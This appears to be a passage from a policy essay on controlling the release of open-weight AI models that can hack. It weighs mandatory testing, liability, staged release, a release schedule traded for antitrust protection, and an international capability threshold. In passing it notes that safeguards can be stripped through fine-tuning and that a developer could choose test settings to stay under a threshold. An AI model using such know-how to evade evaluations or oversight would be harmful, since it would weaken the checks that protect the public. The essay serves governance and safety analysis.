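GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 on general benchmarks, but many programmers could probably have switched to it without much trouble. It was not an adequate replacement for attackers who wanted the best available hacking model, because it only matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the order did not affect. It gave attackers a model they could use without supervision, but it did not replace the abilities the order had taken away.

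An order like this can hold back only abilities that no open model has yet. If the government had kept models that could hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview off the market from June, it would have gained about two months before GLM-5.3 arrived, and Anthropic's legitimate customers would have gone without them throughout.

The timing does not show that Z.ai was responding to the order. Training and preparing a model takes more than a few days, so Z.ai would almost certainly have released GLM-5.2 that month anyway. But the order probably brought Z.ai some customers, and a government that restricts domestic models but not foreign ones gives foreign developers a reason to publish quickly.

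The order worked because Anthropic could switch off its servers. Open weights can't be shut down that way once they are published, so a government has to use its power before publication. In June, the government had no power over Z.ai.

### How the proposals would change the incentive to hurry

The invented example from the section on competition gives a rough way to compare the proposals. In it, a rival is about to launch. The first week of testing prevents $40 million of harm, and each later week prevents half as much as the one before. Four weeks of testing would serve the public best.

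| Rule | Cost of a week's delay | Share of harm the developer bears | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | 10% | 0 |
| Liability, with one case in five traced | $6 million | 20% | 1 |
| Liability, with half of cases traced | $6 million | 50% | 2 |
| Staged release, with hosted sales meanwhile | $1.5 million | 10% | 2 |
| Staged release and liability, with one case in five traced | $1.5 million | 20% | 3 |
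| Four weeks of tests required of all rivals | $3 million | 10% | 4 |

The developer keeps testing as long as another week of it prevents more loss than the delay causes. In the last row, the law sets how long testing lasts. The delay hurts the developer less there because its rival has to wait too, which also gives the developer less reason to evade the rule.

#### Mandatory tests

Requiring testing is the most direct remedy. During the Biden administration, NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to define which models need testing before their weights become widely available. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* now proposes an independent evaluation before any laboratory releases a frontier model in the United States.

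People often object that such tests are pointless for open weights because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example through fine-tuning. That is true, but the developer of a closed model controls who may fine-tune it and can close users' accounts. A better reply is that a regulator can require the developer to test a copy that doesn't refuse requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

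The effect of a testing requirement also depends on what happens when a test is late or the result is bad. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations in which CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Under such a rule, whether testing finishes before release depends on CAISI's staffing. CAISI took three weeks to test GLM-5.2, so a two-week deadline would have allowed the weights to be released before it finished. A late result is still useful for a closed model, but the release of open weights should be paused if CAISI misses the deadline.

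The main objection to mandatory tests is that they bind only the companies within the government's reach and leave the others free to publish first. MacCarthy would respond by barring models that fail the tests from the American market, including Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would keep dangerous models away from ordinary users and make them harder to run at scale. But a model's weights are much easier to copy than a gun, and a determined group needs to get them only once.

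American developers could also challenge a testing requirement in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the constitutional right to free speech probably does not protect weights themselves, but they class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication.

#### Liability

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. It would also leave the developer, who knows the model best, to decide how long to test. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop in the proposal it examined.

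Liability is hard to prove because a victim has to show which model the attacker used. In the table, full liability adds only one week of testing when investigators trace one case in five. A young company may also be unable to pay for a disaster, and a foreign company may never appear in court.

A government could instead put the liability on companies in its jurisdiction. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hosts would then want to see test results before offering a model, and Z.ai or Moonshot would lose American business by publishing without them. But no host can honestly guarantee a model whose training it cannot inspect, so many would drop Chinese models. Such an order would not affect people who run the weights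 on their own machines.

#### Staged release

Under staged release, developers lose less revenue by waiting to publish the weights, because they can sell hosted access during the tests. A law could require a minimum period between hosted access and publication of the weights, and let outside testers examine the weights during that period.

The main objection is that a fixed waiting period could become a formality, as Z.ai's two weeks did with GLM-5.3, so the stages need conditions as well as dates. Companies that earn their money from advertising or chips would benefit less because they do not depend on selling access to the model. Defenders who must keep their data on their own machines would have to wait for the weights.

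#### The Manhattan Institute's trade

American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Company lawyers are often unsure whether researchers may contact their counterparts at a rival, according to Just Security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the laboratories that protection if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

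The think tank mainly wants to win back developers from China. Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 percent. The think tank argues that Chinese models lead partly because American open releases are too irregular for anyone to plan around.

A release schedule could reduce the pressure to rush, because a company whose users expect the new model it has promised every spring gains less from beating a rival by two weeks. But a schedule also creates a deadline, and a laboratory that risks losing its legal protection if it publishes late will want the evaluation to finish on time and clear the model for release. Officials who want American models to win will want the same. Congress could avoid some of this pressure by setting the date each model goes to the evaluators and leaving the release date open.

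The Manhattan Institute concedes that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that this leaves a narrow range. The range would be narrower if the best Chinese open model were itself dangerous, because a careful evaluator would then fail any American model strong enough to compete with it.

#### An international threshold

Governments could agree on a capability level above which no developer publishes weights until it has met common conditions. Only this proposal directly targets the foreign rival, and under it all developers would lose less by waiting. In the race model, the agreement would make a small lead less dangerous.

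MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could agree on safety testing if they limited it to narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two countries already cooperate against online child abuse and scam centres. He would make access to the American market conditional on safety tests to give China a reason to agree, and he argues that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

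China would be giving up a lot, because Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A threshold at the current frontier of open models would mainly affect Chinese companies. American companies could keep selling closed models above it, and Beijing would probably want limits on those too.

The two governments would also need a test that both could run. The American benchmark for hacking is classified, so a Chinese laboratory could not use it to check whether its model was over the threshold. A public test such as ExploitBench would work better, since three separate testers got similar scores for GLM-5.2. But a few software settings spoiled the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose such settings on purpose. An agreement would have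 to specify how testers run the model and let the other side repeat the test before the weights are published.
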